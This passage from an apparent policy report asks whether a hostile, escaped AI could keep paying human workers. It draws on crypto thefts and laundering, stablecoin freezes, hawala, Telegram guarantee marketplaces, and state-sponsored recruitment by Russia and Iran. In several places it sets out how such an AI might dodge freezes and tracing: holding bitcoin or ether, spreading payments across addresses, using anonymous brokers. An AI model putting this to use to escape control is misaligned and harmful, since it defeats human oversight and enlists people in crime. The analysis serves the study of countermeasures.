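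A coinjoin hides a small sum better than a large one. If nine of the ten coins in the example are stolen, each coin that comes out has a 90% chance of belonging to the thief, and a cautious exchange might refuse them all. The same service would hide a month's wages for five people much better, because the wages would be a tiny part of what went in.

Even coinjoins often depend on one person, because someone has to coordinate the participants. A pseudonymous figure called Kruw coordinated most of the $342 million. Coordinators can refuse coins, and zkSNACKs, a company that ran a popular coinjoin service, began doing so in 2022. It closed the service in 2024, and others, including Kruw, took over its users.

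The laundering has not hidden the money completely. Within five days of the theft, Elliptic had found 12,000 wallets and more than 40,000 transactions connected with it. That counts against the anonymity Marino and Juels describe, at least for a theft this famous. But even when investigators can trace the bitcoin, they cannot stop it until it reaches a company that will cooperate.

### Why so little of the Bybit money was recovered

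TraderTraitor also carried out the Bybit theft. Eleven days later, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, reported that about 3% of the money was frozen, 77% was still traceable and 20% had "gone dark". The thieves had already converted 83% of the money into bitcoin, and 72% had passed through THORChain. After the Binance theft, Tether, Circle and Arbitrum's council froze 44% of the stolen funds, according to Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026).

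The mix of tokens explains most of the difference, though the speed of the response and companies' willingness to help may also have contributed. The Bybit thieves took almost entirely ether, along with some tokens that represent ether locked up to earn interest, so Tether and Circle had hardly anything to block. But one issuer of the interest-earning tokens recovered about $43 million worth of them because its system delays withdrawals.

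The Binance theft allows a cleaner comparison, because the same thieves took freezable and unfreezable coins on the same night. Issuers blocked well over $2 billion in stablecoins, while the thieves kept the bitcoin and the ether on Ethereum. Differences in speed or willingness to help can't explain that gap, because the alarm went out for all the coins at the same time and the same companies and police forces responded.

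Speed still mattered for the stablecoins. If Tether and Circle had taken two days, the thieves would presumably have exchanged most of their tokens for other assets, and the blocked share might have been closer to Bybit's. A fast response could have helped Bybit very little, because ether has no issuer who could freeze it.

Willingness to help had a limited effect. In both cases, issuers cooperated and THORChain's operators refused. If the operators had agreed, they could have slowed the laundering considerably, but they couldn't have taken the ether out of the thieves' wallets.

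Two thefts are a small sample, but they suggest that a hostile AI could avoid most issuer freezes by keeping its savings in bitcoin or ether. However, the prices of both coins rise and fall sharply, so an amount that pays five workers one month might pay only four the next. Many workers would also rather be paid in dollars or stablecoins (tokens worth a dollar). If the AI converted its savings into stablecoins only on payday, an issuer would have a few minutes to freeze them and would need to know the address beforehand.

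### What North Korea has that an AI may lack

North Korea has stolen about $12.8 billion in crypto in 100 incidents since 2017, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*. It took $7.4 billion of that in 2026, and the Binance theft accounts for half of the total. TRM Labs' figures imply that North Korea had stolen about $5.4 billion by the end of 2025, but Chainalysis, another tracing company, had counted $6.75 billion by then, according to The Record's *Over $3.4 billion in crypto stolen throughout 2025*. The two companies presumably disagree about which thefts to blame on North Korea. Both sell tracing services and have some interest in the problem looking large, but the blockchain records behind their biggest cases are public.

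These are enormous sums for a poor country. *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (Lee, 2026) puts the Binance theft at 22% of North Korea's annual output. Reuters put it at around a sixth, apparently using a higher estimate of the country's economy. Financial controls have not stopped North Korea from getting money. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs told Reuters that the thieves "don't have to get a lot off" to make the operation worthwhile.

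But North Korea has several advantages that a hostile AI might not. Its hackers work for a government that won't arrest them or hand them over. Promising students reportedly get three to five years of special training. The country has also earned an estimated $22 billion since 2022 by supporting Russia's war in Ukraine, so it doesn't depend on any one theft and can wait the months or even years that Redbord expects the laundering to take. An AI that had to pay for its servers every month might have to move its coins while exchanges were still looking for them.

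North Korea also has established partners for laundering what it steals. Michael Barnhart, a researcher who has followed its hackers for years, told Greig's publication that TraderTraitor usually hands stolen funds directly to Chinese money launderers in return for a lump sum or a percentage. Chainalysis likewise found that North Korea relies heavily on Chinese-language laundering networks. These partners have dealt with North Koreans many times and know there will be more business. A newly escaped AI would have no such record. Smart contracts might partly make up for the lack of one, as Marino and Juels suggest, but the thefts don't test that idea, because North Korea already had partners who trusted it.

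An AI could do without some of these advantages. It wouldn't need years of training, and it could manage 12,000 wallets without a staff. Elliptic found no evidence that AI agents made the decisions in the Binance laundering, so nobody has yet seen how well an AI would launder money. Thieves can also succeed without a state's backing. They stole more than $3.4 billion in crypto in 2025, and Chainalysis attributed at least $2.02 billion of it to North Korea. That leaves up to about $1.4 billion stolen by everyone else, and a hostile AI would need only a tiny fraction of that to pay a few workers.

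The thefts are also unusually favourable cases for freezing. Binance noticed its loss almost at once, the whole industry heard about it, and everyone agreed that the money was stolen, yet more than half of it escaped freezing. If an AI had earned the same USDC by selling software under a borrowed name, there would have been no victim to report it, and Circle would not have known which address to block.

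## Turning hidden money into pay a worker can spend

Even if nobody has frozen a hostile AI's coins, its workers need to pay for rent and food, and few landlords take bitcoin. Either someone exchanges the crypto for local money, or the workers find shops that accept it directly.

### Whose identity an off-ramp checks

A worker who receives crypto has several ways to cash it in.

| Off-ramp | How the worker gets money | Identity check |
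|---|---|---|
| Licensed exchange | Sells the crypto and withdraws to a bank account | Yes |
| Crypto payment card | The card company sells crypto whenever the worker buys something | Usually |
| Crypto cash machine | Sends crypto to the machine and takes out banknotes | Depends on the country and the amount |
| Peer-to-peer trader | Sells to another private person for a bank transfer or cash | Many platforms check; private deals have no check |
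| Over-the-counter broker | Agrees a price with a dealer, often for a larger sum | Licensed brokers check; informal ones often don't |
| Cash courier | Meets someone who hands over banknotes | No |

Peer-to-peer platforms work much like RentAHuman's escrow. The platform holds the seller's crypto until the buyer's money reaches the seller's bank account, then releases the crypto to the buyer. To the seller's bank, this looks like a transfer between two private individuals. The United States expects such platforms to check their users, and prosecutes some that don't. In December 2025, one platform pleaded guilty to conspiring to run an unlicensed money business and to break the rules against money laundering, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

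The off-ramp checks the worker's identity, not the AI's. The worker is a real person with a passport who may have done nothing wrong, so the requirements that make it hard for an AI to open a bank account are no obstacle.

An exchange can also hold a deposit if tracing software links the coins to a known theft. Coins the AI had earned by honest work would pass this check.

Licensed exchanges are more useful once investigators have found one worker. The exchange can tell them which address paid that worker, and the public ledger may show who else that address paid. An AI could make this harder by using a different address for each worker, but the coins might still come from the same source.

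Some exchanges are less helpful. On November 6, 2026, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, ordered American financial institutions to stop sending money or crypto to the exchange MEXC or accepting any from it. The Treasury accused MEXC of handling at least $16 billion of transactions linked to sanctions evasion and cybercrime over five years, according to HedgeCo.Net's *FinCEN Ordered U.S. Financial Institutions to Cut Off MEXC Global* (2026). MEXC replied that it was operating normally and had begun an independent review of its controls.

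The order takes effect in December and binds American firms, so a worker in Lagos may still be able to sell crypto on MEXC. The exchange processed more than $1 billion a day in September. At that rate, five workers who each sold $4,000 of crypto a month would account for less than a millionth of its monthly volume.

### Stablecoins as everyday money

Workers don't need an off-ramp if they can buy what they need with stablecoins. This already happens in some countries with weak currencies or a shortage of dollars. Shops in Venezuela and Bolivia, for example, have accepted USDT or priced goods in it.

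The largest recent figures come from China, which has treated all crypto transactions as illegal since 2021. People there moved $104.1 billion in stablecoins through self-custody wallets in the year to June 2026, according to Chainalysis figures in International Business Times' *China's Crypto Ban Pushed $104 Billion in Stablecoin Payments Outside Regulated Firms* (2026). No bank or exchange checked these payments. The number of wallets sending stablecoins this way grew 43-fold in just over two years. In Hong Kong, where crypto firms can get a licence, the money went through those firms instead.

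China's ban therefore removed the businesses that would have checked identities, while the payments continued. A government that banned crypto to stop a hostile AI could also lose those identity checks without stopping the payments.

Probably few of these payments were for everyday purchases like groceries. The $104.1 billion moved in 18.1 million transfers, or about $5,750 each, which looks more like companies settling invoices. There were also only about 50,000 transfers a day in a country of 1.4 billion people. But the wallets held just $3.1 billion on average, so each token changed hands roughly every 11 days. People were spending the tokens rather than saving them, and if a supplier accepts USDT because other suppliers do, it has little reason to convert the tokens.

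The more places accept stablecoins, the less an off-ramp check can achieve, which leaves the issuer's freeze as the main control.

### Hawala

Informal value transfer is much older than crypto and can deliver cash in places with few banks. The best-known form is hawala, which is common in South Asia, the Middle East and East Africa. Some governments license its brokers and others ban them.

Suppose someone in Dubai wants to pay a mechanic in Karachi $1,000:

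1. The payer gives a broker in Dubai $1,020 in cash, of which $20 is the fee.
2. The Dubai broker sends the amount and a code word to a broker in Karachi.
3. The mechanic gives the Karachi broker the code word and collects rupees worth $1,000.
4. The Dubai broker now owes the Karachi broker $1,000, although no money has crossed a border.
5. A week later, a family in Karachi wants to send $700 to a son in Dubai. They pay the Karachi broker, the Dubai broker pays the son, and the debt falls to $300.
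6. The Dubai broker settles the rest by sending $300 worth of phone parts to the Karachi broker's shop.

No bank handled the mechanic's pay. Even if the brokers had settled the last $300 by bank transfer, the bank would have seen two small traders doing business and learned nothing about the mechanic.

The system depends on the Karachi broker paying out $1,000 because of a message. Where hawala is illegal, a cheated broker can't go to court, so brokers tend to work with relatives, or with people from the same town or trade whom they have known for years. They also have a financial reason to be honest. If the two brokers handle 20 transfers a week and each earns $10 per transfer, each makes over $10,000 a year from the partnership. A broker who stole $1,000 would lose more than they gained, especially once other brokers heard about it.

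An AI would find it very hard to become a broker, because it has no cash in Karachi and no relative there who would lend it some. It could be a customer, since customers pay in advance and the broker takes little risk on them. But someone has to carry the $1,020 into the shop in Dubai, so an AI using traditional hawala needs at least one human helper. That helper will have met the broker and could describe the broker to the police.

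A broker who accepts crypto removes the need for this helper. In Chainalysis's annual crime report, Chris Urben of the investigations firm Nardello & Co says that Chinese laundering networks have moved rapidly from informal ledgers of this kind to crypto. His remark is about Chinese networks, so it doesn't show how many hawala brokers in Karachi or Mogadishu would accept USDT from a stranger.

### Chinese-language laundering networks

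According to the same chapter, Chinese-language networks laundered $16.1 billion in crypto in 2025, about a fifth of all the crypto laundering Chainalysis could identify. The company found 1,799 active wallets, up from a handful a few years earlier.

Several kinds of business make up these networks. "Running point" brokers recruit people to rent out their bank or exchange accounts, and say in their advertisements that the recruits bear all the legal consequences. Groups of money mules, known as motorcades, pass funds through many accounts, withdraw cash and meet customers in person, and some claim to have teams in Africa. Informal over-the-counter brokers exchange crypto without asking for identification. Other dealers openly sell stolen crypto at a discount.

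China limits how much money its citizens can take out of the country. Tom Keatinge of RUSI told Chainalysis that the networks grew so fast because wealthy citizens who want to get around the limit need money abroad, while criminals in Europe and North America have money there that they want to get rid of. A broker who serves both can match them, much as the Dubai broker matched the mechanic's pay with the family's gift to their son.

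North Korea is an important customer of specialised services such as the Cambodian company Huione. Its hackers use these services more than other thieves do, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea Steals Over $2bn in Crypto in 2025*. RUSI's *North Korea turns to crime networks, mules to launder stolen crypto* (2026) warns that investigators must now follow the money off the blockchain, into organised crime groups and cash.

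This dependence on people is a weakness that a hostile AI would share. Chainalysis found that the automated services work quickly and consistently, but mules and account renters are erratic because a person has to make each transfer. Dealers in stolen crypto completed very large transfers in an average of 1.6 minutes in late 2025, while Tether took 37 minutes to block its tokens after the Binance theft. But swapping one token for another still leaves the customer with crypto, and turning that into banknotes in a particular town requires someone available nearby.

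### Marketplaces for strangers

Hawala brokers trust each other because of their shared history, which a newly escaped AI would lack. Guarantee marketplaces let strangers trade without that history. They are groups of channels on the messaging app Telegram where vendors advertise laundering, stolen data and other services. The buyer sends stablecoins to the marketplace's operator, who holds them until the vendor does the job. Buyers also leave ratings and reviews.

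Anonymity is normal on these marketplaces, so a customer who never showed a face or kept a fixed name would not seem strange. Tajin Group, a Chinese-speaking fraud crew, traded at least 100 Telegram usernames and used virtual phone numbers that need no SIM card, according to IntelFusions' *Fraud vendor buys 100 Telegram names to stay untraceable* (2026). IntelFusions adds that criminals use the marketplaces to recruit for crimes that need someone physically present. An AI could therefore look for brokers and workers in the same place, though the workers would be professional fraudsters.

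The largest marketplace belonged to Huione and handled $31 billion before it closed. Xinbi, the second largest, opened in 2022 and has handled at least $24 billion. Both figures come from *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026). Governments and Telegram have repeatedly tried to close these businesses, and FinCEN (2026) describes how Huione responded each time.

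| Date | Measure | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Cambodia revoked the licence of Huione's payment company, Huione Pay | Another company, H-Pay, got a licence by June and took over its offices |
| May 2025 | FinCEN proposed to cut Huione off from US banks, and Telegram removed its marketplace | The marketplace sent customers to Tudou, a rival in which it had announced in December 2024 that it was buying a stake |
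| October 2025 | FinCEN made the cut-off final | H-Pay signs had replaced Huione Pay signs by November |
| April 2026 | Cambodia revoked H-Pay's licence | FinCEN expects another successor and has proposed a rule that would cover it in advance |

Tudou's daily income rose about 70-fold after Telegram banned Huione, and Elliptic found more than 30 other marketplaces gaining customers. Telegram had removed Xinbi on the same day, but Xinbi soon returned. Many vendors didn't have to start again because they already had accounts elsewhere. TRM Labs reported in *Huione Guarantee and Xinbi Still Operating on Telegram Despite Ban* that some of Huione's vendors were also using Xinbi. Tajin Group left a smaller marketplace, Dabai, in April 2026 and was selling on Xinbi by about May.

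Chainalysis concluded that the ban left vendors' operations "uninterrupted", which is a little too strong if it also means their customers. In December 2025, so many people tried to withdraw their money from H-Pay that it posted a notice about a "Deferred Payment Plan" on the door of its headquarters. FinCEN doesn't explain what caused the run. Still, it showed that workers take a risk when they keep their wages with a payment company that is evading regulators.

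In September 2026, the United States took stronger action against Xinbi, imposing sanctions, seizing $52.8 million from 52 wallets and obtaining a warrant for the Telegram channels. The criminal marketplace used USDT for every payment, so it depended on the stablecoin's issuer, Tether, which cooperates with the police and helped with the wallets. Xinbi's operators announced a move to USDD, a stablecoin that is harder to seize. USDD is less useful for a payroll because workers can spend it in far fewer places.

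The administrators of #8 Park, a compound used for online scams, made H-Pay the mandatory payment platform there, so workers had no choice about what to accept. People who control a site and its shops can pay workers in almost anything, and outside institutions have little influence over those payments. But this requires land, guards and goods from outside, and an AI would need human allies to provide them.

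### What laundering costs

Stolen crypto sells at a discount, which is roughly what it costs the holder to get rid of it. Chainalysis found dealers offering it at 10–20% below the normal rate to compensate buyers for the risk of seizure or prosecution. If a worker had to accept that discount, the AI would have to send $28 to $31 for the worker to get $25.

Some laundering is much cheaper. American investigators have reported that Chinese brokers charge drug cartels as little as 1–2% to launder their cash, well below what older Latin American networks charged. The brokers can charge so little because they also earn money from wealthy Chinese customers who want the dollars. The price might rise if China relaxed its limits on taking money abroad.

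Clean crypto can sell for more than the market rate. Informal brokers charge a premium for "White U", USDT that they describe as having no criminal history, although Chainalysis found that the same brokers regularly deal with laundering services. An AI that had earned its coins honestly would therefore not have to accept a discount to launder them.

Delivering cash by courier makes sense for large sums but is too expensive for one person's pay. One motorcade asked for an extra 30,000 yuan (about $4,220) for a long trip, more than the $4,000 monthly wage in the earlier example.

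Many of these prices come from advertisements, so they are poor evidence of what customers pay. Vendors may charge a regular customer less or steal from a new one. Even at the highest of these rates, the AI would keep at least 80% of its money. That is a tolerable loss for an employer with nothing else to spend it on, so the price of laundering is unlikely to stop the payments by itself. The chance of choosing a dishonest broker may be a bigger problem, because an AI can't go to the police or send someone to collect a debt.

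### How much illicit money governments seize

Nobody knows how much money criminals launder, and the estimates for crypto alone disagree widely. Chainalysis counted $82 billion of crypto laundering in 2025. *The Money Laundering Surge* (Corwell, 2026) gives $158 billion. The gap is even larger for Chinese-language laundering networks. A US Senate Banking Committee document cites about $16 billion from Chainalysis and over $100 billion from TRM Labs.

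The two companies may be counting different things. Chainalysis leaves guarantee marketplaces out of its total because these marketplaces hold money for launderers but don't control the laundering. A company that included them could easily get a much larger number, and might count the same dollar twice, once when it entered the marketplace and again when it reached the vendor.

Criminals also launder large sums through banks. MEXC's *FinCEN finds $312B Chinese laundering in U.S. banks* (2025) reports that FinCEN found $312 billion of suspicious transactions linked to Chinese networks in US banks between 2020 and 2024, and compares this with $189 billion of illicit crypto over five years. Not all suspicious transactions are criminal, and MEXC, the exchange that FinCEN has since ordered American firms to avoid, had an interest in a comparison that favors crypto. But Corwell agrees that cash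 couriers, shell companies and banks still carry hundreds of billions. These routes would stay open even if every crypto off-ramp were closed.

In the best-known estimate, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime said in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze less than 1% of criminal money, and probably around 0.2%. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2016 that European authorities froze about 2.2% of criminal proceeds and eventually confiscated about 1.1%.

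Neither percentage is precise, because governments keep incomplete records of what they seize and researchers have to infer criminals' total income from sources such as surveys of drug use. The conclusion that authorities recover only a small share of that income is more reliable. Even if criminals earned only a third of what the UN assumed, the authorities would still have recovered less than 1%.

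These estimates are harder to apply to a hostile AI. Police never look for most criminal money, but they would search urgently for the money of an AI they knew to be dangerous. After the Binance theft, for example, companies and officials stopped nearly half of the money. An AI that nobody suspected would probably lose even less than ordinary criminals do.

Comparing seizures with turnover can also make enforcement look weaker than it is. The $52.8 million seized from Xinbi was only 0.2% of the $24 billion that had passed through the marketplace, but nearly all of that money had already left its wallets, and officials could seize only what was there that day. They may have taken a large part of what the operators had, including $12 million in two wallets that collected payments from vendors. An AI that saved up for years would risk a similar loss, which it could mostly avoid by paying out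 its income every week.

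## Hostile states and armed groups that kept paying people

Criminals keep most of their money, but that doesn't show whether their workers get paid. An employer can lose half its income and still pay everyone, or have plenty of money but no way to get it to its workers. The best evidence on pay comes from two armed groups that ran large payrolls in wartime, the Islamic State and Hamas, and from two governments, Russia and Iran, that hire strangers online for sabotage and spying. Another case is Iraq's government, which stopped paying its own employees in areas the Islamic State held.

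| Payer | People paid | Channel | Pressure on the money | Pay and headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State, 2015–16 | Thousands of fighters, no exact count | Cash | Air strikes on oil and cash stores, loss of taxes on Iraqi state salaries | Pay halved, then cut again; some fighters left |
| Iraqi government, in areas the Islamic State held | Up to 400,000 | Bank transfers, cards, private money firms | The government stopped the payments itself | Pay ended in 2015 |
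| Hamas, 2024–25 | About 30,000 civil servants, plus fighters | Cash, handed over in secret | Closed banks, blocked aid, attacks on the people carrying cash | Civil servants' pay fell to perhaps a tenth; no clear fall in their number |
| Russia, 2022–26 | 172 known recruits | Mostly crypto, also cash and bank transfers | Sanctions, identity checks at some exchanges, arrests | Recruits keep coming, though many don't get the full sum |
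| Iran, in Israel, 2023–26 | At least 70 people arrested | Mostly crypto | Mainly arrests | Recruitment attempts rose sharply in 2025 |

### The Islamic State's pay cuts

The Islamic State (IS) captured about a third of Iraq and much of eastern Syria, and governed the area with its own taxes and police. US Treasury official Daniel Glaser testified in the US House of Representatives' *Stopping the Money Flow* (2016) that IS took in almost $1 billion in 2015. Most of that came from oil and extortion inside its territory, so foreign banks had little of it to freeze.

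In late 2015 IS halved its fighters' pay. CNN (2016) quoted the leaked memo, which the researcher Aymenn Jawad al-Tamimi had obtained. In it, IS cited unspecified "exceptional circumstances" and exempted no one, whatever their position, but promised to keep distributing food twice a month. According to Middle East Eye's *Recession hits IS as fighters' salaries slashed in half*, Syrian fighters' pay fell to about $200 a month and foreign fighters' pay fell to $400.

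Pay fell again the next year. A budget for Aleppo province, which Islamic State Archives (2023) translated, suggests a 20% cut around October 2016. Basic pay and the extra payment for each wife both fell from $50 to $40 a month.

These sums are so far below $200 that the earlier press figures may have been too high. A pay table from early 2016, which Middle East Forum described, also contradicts reports of lavish salaries, though it leaves out bonuses. The percentage cuts come from the group's own documents and are more reliable than the dollar amounts.

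Some fighters left. Andrew Keller of the US State Department told the same hearing that the pay cut had led many to defect, while Glaser, in The Washington Times (2016), spoke only of "a number of" defectors. Neither gave a figure, and both worked for departments that ran the campaign against IS's finances and wanted to show results. Mosul Eye's *Dispatch № 110* (2015), written in the occupied city, instead attributed a fall in local volunteers to IS's new practice of sending recruits to the front within days of their joining.

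### Bombs, oil prices and lost taxes

Several things reduced IS's income at about the same time. American and allied air strikes cut its oil revenue by up to a third, according to Keller. Glaser put that revenue at about $500 million a year in The Forward's *ISIS Fighters Hit With 50% Pay Cut*, so the strikes cost IS up to roughly $170 million a year. Aircraft also hit nearly two dozen cash stores and burned at least tens of millions of dollars.

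IS lost about as much when Baghdad stopped paying state employees in IS territory. Baghdad had been sending them around $2 billion a year, according to The Washington Institute, and IS taxed this at 10% or more. At 10%, IS lost around $200 million a year.

Together, the two annual losses equal a little over a third of the group's income, enough to force a pay cut. But IS was also getting only $10–15 for a barrel of oil instead of $25–30, according to The Irish Times' *Isis cuts fighters’ and workers’ salaries by 50 per cent*, and the falling Syrian pound made imports more expensive.

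Officials mainly credited the bombing. Keller called air strikes the most effective method so far, and in 2017 UN Security Council monitors also attributed the group's worsening finances mainly to military pressure. A decision about payments reduced IS's yearly income about as much as the strikes on its oil did, according to the figures above, but those figures are weak. Adam Szubin, then in charge of the Treasury's work on terrorist finance, told the Combating Terrorism Center that his information came in snapshots and didn't let him compare one year with the next.

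IS also passed part of the loss on to the people it ruled. It raised taxes and extorted more, according to Glaser, and Mosul Eye reported that the religious police had to pay their own salaries from fines, which rose steeply. Years later, its branch in Somalia lost income after a military offensive, when local business owners refused to cooperate. Groups linked to the branch's finance office turned to kidnapping, according to a UN report described by Okaz, and demanded quick ransoms of $50 to $100 through mobile payment apps.

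### Iraq stops paying its own employees

The Iraqi government took more than a year to stop paying salaries in areas outside its control. The cabinet decided in June 2014 to withhold them until the fighting ended, according to AFP's *Iraq withholds pay for employees in militant-held areas* (2014). But in February 2015 a former deputy governor told Rudaw that the government was still sending about $16 million a month to civil servants in Mosul, partly by transfer and partly through bank cards (*Baghdad still pays billions on salaries in ISIS-held Mosul*).

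Rudaw also cited a report that IS took half of the money sent to Mosul. That share can't have applied everywhere, because half of $2 billion would be $1 billion a year, as much as IS earned from all sources.

The Iraqi government first tried to keep paying its employees while bypassing IS. It sent the money to another city, where an authorised person passed it on through private firms in Mosul. According to Al Arabiya's *Despair, hardship as Iraq cuts off wages in ISIS cities* (2015), IS controlled these firms. The government then stopped the payments in the summer of 2015.

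As many as 400,000 people lost their pay. The government promised to reimburse them once it recaptured their cities, and anyone who escaped could claim their wages elsewhere. More people seemed to escape after the payments stopped, although IS tried to prevent them. A clothes seller in Mosul said his business had fallen by around 70%, and a shopkeeper's customers were now mostly militants. IS cut some fighters' pay by 30% at about the same time, but nobody could establish whether this was connected to the stopped payments.

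A retired policeman, Younes Khalaf, predicted that more people would join IS because it still paid a salary. About three months later, Mosul Eye reported fewer local volunteers, which counts against his prediction, at least in Mosul. But the danger of the front line could have deterred some people whom poverty might otherwise have persuaded to join, partly offsetting the effect he predicted.

The cut-off worked because the Iraqi government was the payer and knew where its employees lived. But the government couldn't withhold only the part that IS took. If the tax was 10%, Baghdad withheld $10 from its own citizens for every $1 it denied to IS. If a government couldn't identify a hostile AI's payments and closed a whole payment channel instead, the ratio might be much worse, because the AI's share of the money would probably be far below 10%.

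### Hamas's cash payroll

In 2014 Hamas, the armed group that governs Gaza, had about 43,000 people on its payroll, including some 13,000 under arms, and couldn't pay them, according to a Council on Foreign Relations article. Egypt had closed smuggling tunnels that Hamas taxed, and Iran had reduced or ended its support because Hamas and Iran backed opposite sides in Syria. The article argued that Hamas started that summer's war with Israel because it was short of cash. That motive is hard to prove, but an employer that can't meet its payroll may become more dangerous instead of giving up.

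Hamas was better prepared for the war that began in October 2023. It had hidden about $700 million in cash in tunnels, according to Ynet's *How Hamas secretly moves millions to pay members during the Gaza war*. In September 2024, The Press Service of Israel reported that Hamas had just paid its fighters in full and made partial payments to thousands of its 27,000 civil servants.

By spring 2025, Hamas was struggling to pay its people. In March, Israel had cut off humanitarian aid, some of which Hamas had been seizing and selling. Israel Hayom (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that salary payments had stopped and that even senior fighters and political staff were on reduced pay. Israeli attacks had killed or scattered the people who handled the money.

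Payments had resumed by August. For *Hamas Continues to Pay Members during Gaza War*, Abualouf (2025) spoke to three civil servants who had just received nearly $300 each. Tens of thousands of employees were getting 20% of their pre-war salary every ten weeks. If that means 20% of one month's salary, they were earning about 9% of what they earned before the war.

Hamas handed out salaries in person. In AFP's *Coffee and cash* (2025), one employee said he had received a text inviting him "for a coffee" at a set time near a school where displaced people were sheltering. According to The Jewish Chronicle, the system was slow and dangerous because Israel regularly attacked the people who distributed the salaries.

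A shortage of stored cash might not explain the low pay. Hamas paid about 30,000 civil servants a total of $7 million every ten weeks, according to NDTV's *How Hamas Is Paying Salaries Despite Collapse Of Gaza's Economy*. At that rate, $700 million would last about 19 years. Hamas may have lost much of the money or spent it on fighters, but it may also have had cash that it couldn't safely deliver.

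Financial controls played little part in this, because Gaza's banks had stopped working and couldn't refuse payments. Bombing, the blockade and the killing of money handlers reduced the pay, but Hamas still had about as many civil servants on its payroll as the year before. The two counts come from different sources and don't show how many people were still working.

One reason to stay with Hamas may have been food. A widow told The Jewish Chronicle that her children cried as they watched neighbours with Hamas connections receive parcels and sacks of flour. People in a ruined economy also have few other jobs to go to. But someone in Manila or Warsaw would leave if an anonymous online employer cut their pay by 90%.

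### Strangers who work for Russia and Iran

Russia's recruits more closely resemble the people a hostile AI might hire. After European governments expelled hundreds of Russian officers over the invasion of Ukraine, Russian intelligence began to recruit civilians through Telegram and similar apps. *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), an update by the counter-terrorism institute ICCT and the think tank Globsec, counts 151 incidents in Europe between February 2022 and February 2026, and 172 people who took part. About 95% of them had no formal connection to Russian intelligence, and with one exception, those who sympathised with the Kremlin also acted for money.

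Recruiters often start with a small, simple job and then offer more money for something worse. RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing* gives a range of rates, and journalists, police and prosecutors have reported others.

| Job | Payer | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti | Russia | A few dollars |
| Installing a camera | Russia | $400 |
| Setting fire to a NATO vehicle in Lithuania | Russia | $1,500 offered |
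| Attacking a Ukrainian-linked site in Poland | Russia | $3,000 offered |
| Burning down a site in Wrocław, Poland | Russia | $4,000 offered |
| Murder | Russia | Up to $10,000 offered |
| Burning down a London warehouse | Russia | £9,000 (about $12,300), later reduced |
| Tasks by one soldier | Iran | $21 |
| Tasks by an air-defence reservist | Iran | $1,000 |
| Tasks by a network of seven people | Iran | About $300,000 in total |

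Undercover journalists reported the offers in Lithuania and for the Ukrainian-linked site, and The Insider described their work. The Week's *The secret lives of Russian saboteurs* reported the Wrocław offer, The Moscow Times (2026) reported the London fee, and Fox News reported the Iranian payments.

Even if each of the 172 known recruits had received $10,000, Russia would have spent only $1.7 million on them over four years. Western sanctions have cost Russia far more than that, but a government under sanctions can still easily afford a payroll of this size.

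Most of the pay goes through crypto. In 2024 a Canadian teenager, Laken Pavan, received about $600 in bitcoin for reconnaissance in Poland. The coins came from a mining pool, which combines the work of thousands of miners, so investigators couldn't tell who had supplied them. In another case, three saboteurs received around $1,000 each in USDT from the same wallet. It probably belonged to a broker in Ukraine who changed cash into crypto.

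Nobody used mixing in either case. According to RUSI, Russia's handlers care more about speed than about their agents' safety, and the informal brokers provide enough anonymity. The three payments from one wallet also show how investigators might find a recruit before an attack, by watching a wallet that has already paid someone else. But the authorities usually identify the wallets only after an arrest. In RUSI's *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026), Kinga Redlowska, who co-wrote the paper, blamed slow cooperation between countries for this.

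Because of identity checks, Pavan had to travel from Denmark, where he was staying, to Poland to turn his $600 into cash. Poland reportedly has more than 200 crypto exchange desks. RUSI considers such desks the most vulnerable point in the chain, but there are many of them. One workshop participant found 15 informal operators on a single street in Toronto. Investigators have to visit each desk to learn its wallet address, which the owner can change with a few clicks. RUSI suggests that governments could require desks to keep a fixed address or one that auditors can check.

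Many recruits never receive what their handlers promised, and financial controls are rarely the reason. The 18-year-old who set fire to an IKEA shop in Vilnius got a used car instead of €10,000. Dylan Earl, who organised the London fire, lost part of his fee because he hadn't waited for final confirmation. New recruits still keep coming, so an employer without a reputation for paying can find people. It may help that some of them get paid for a small job first. The study *Russia’s low-level agents* examined 145 people and found that Russia reused them quite often, although officials often call them disposable.

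Iran uses much the same method in Israel. New Lines Magazine's *Dozens of Israelis Were Recruited via Telegram to Spy for Iran* (2026) reports that Israel has arrested at least 70 of its citizens, and that Iranian agents found nearly all of them on social media and paid them in crypto. Most were young and poor, and none seemed to have acted out of conviction. A 14-year-old received $1,170 in crypto, according to International Business Times UK's *At Least 60 Israelis Have Now Been Charged With Spying for Iran*.

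Arrests haven't ended the recruitment. Israel's security service, Shin Bet, counted 400% more recruitment attempts in 2025 than in 2024. It stopped 120 incidents that year, and prosecutors indicted 25 people. Part of the increase may reflect better detection, and nobody knows how many more people would have accepted without the arrests. The soldier who got $21 has spent a year and a half in prison, which ought to discourage others who hear about it.

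### Whether the recruits knew

Everyone on the IS and Hamas payrolls knew whom they worked for. Awareness varied widely among Russia's recruits. ICCT identified 26 people with clear pro-Kremlin views, and all but one knew they were working for Russian intelligence. They tended to get the best pay, often several thousand euros, probably because they would attempt more sophisticated attacks. Teenagers and young adults often didn't know who the client was. ICCT doesn't give the overall share of recruits who knew they were working for Russia.

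One group can include both people who know they are working for a hostile state and people who don't. Earl knew he was working for Russia, and ICCT counts his group among the believers. But the three young men who set the fire did not know, according to *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026). Investigators who looked only at those three would have traced the arson to a local man who paid for it.

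Recruiters also pretend to be someone else. After one arson attempt failed, Russian handlers offered a bounty in a white supremacist Telegram group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived in the house. Russian-backed channels posing as British far-right groups offered £2,500 for burning a police vehicle. In Israel, Ali Jaber took what looked like temporary work from someone called "Joan", according to Saltzman. He photographed a traffic circle in Eilat and a room on the air base where he was doing renovations. Prosecutors say he knew he was in contact with a foreign agent.

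Their evidence supports the third premise of the argument against a cut-off, that enough people will work for an employer they have never met. Some recruits committed arson without knowing who wanted it done, and ordinary errands require much less willingness than arson.

### The cases that don't get counted

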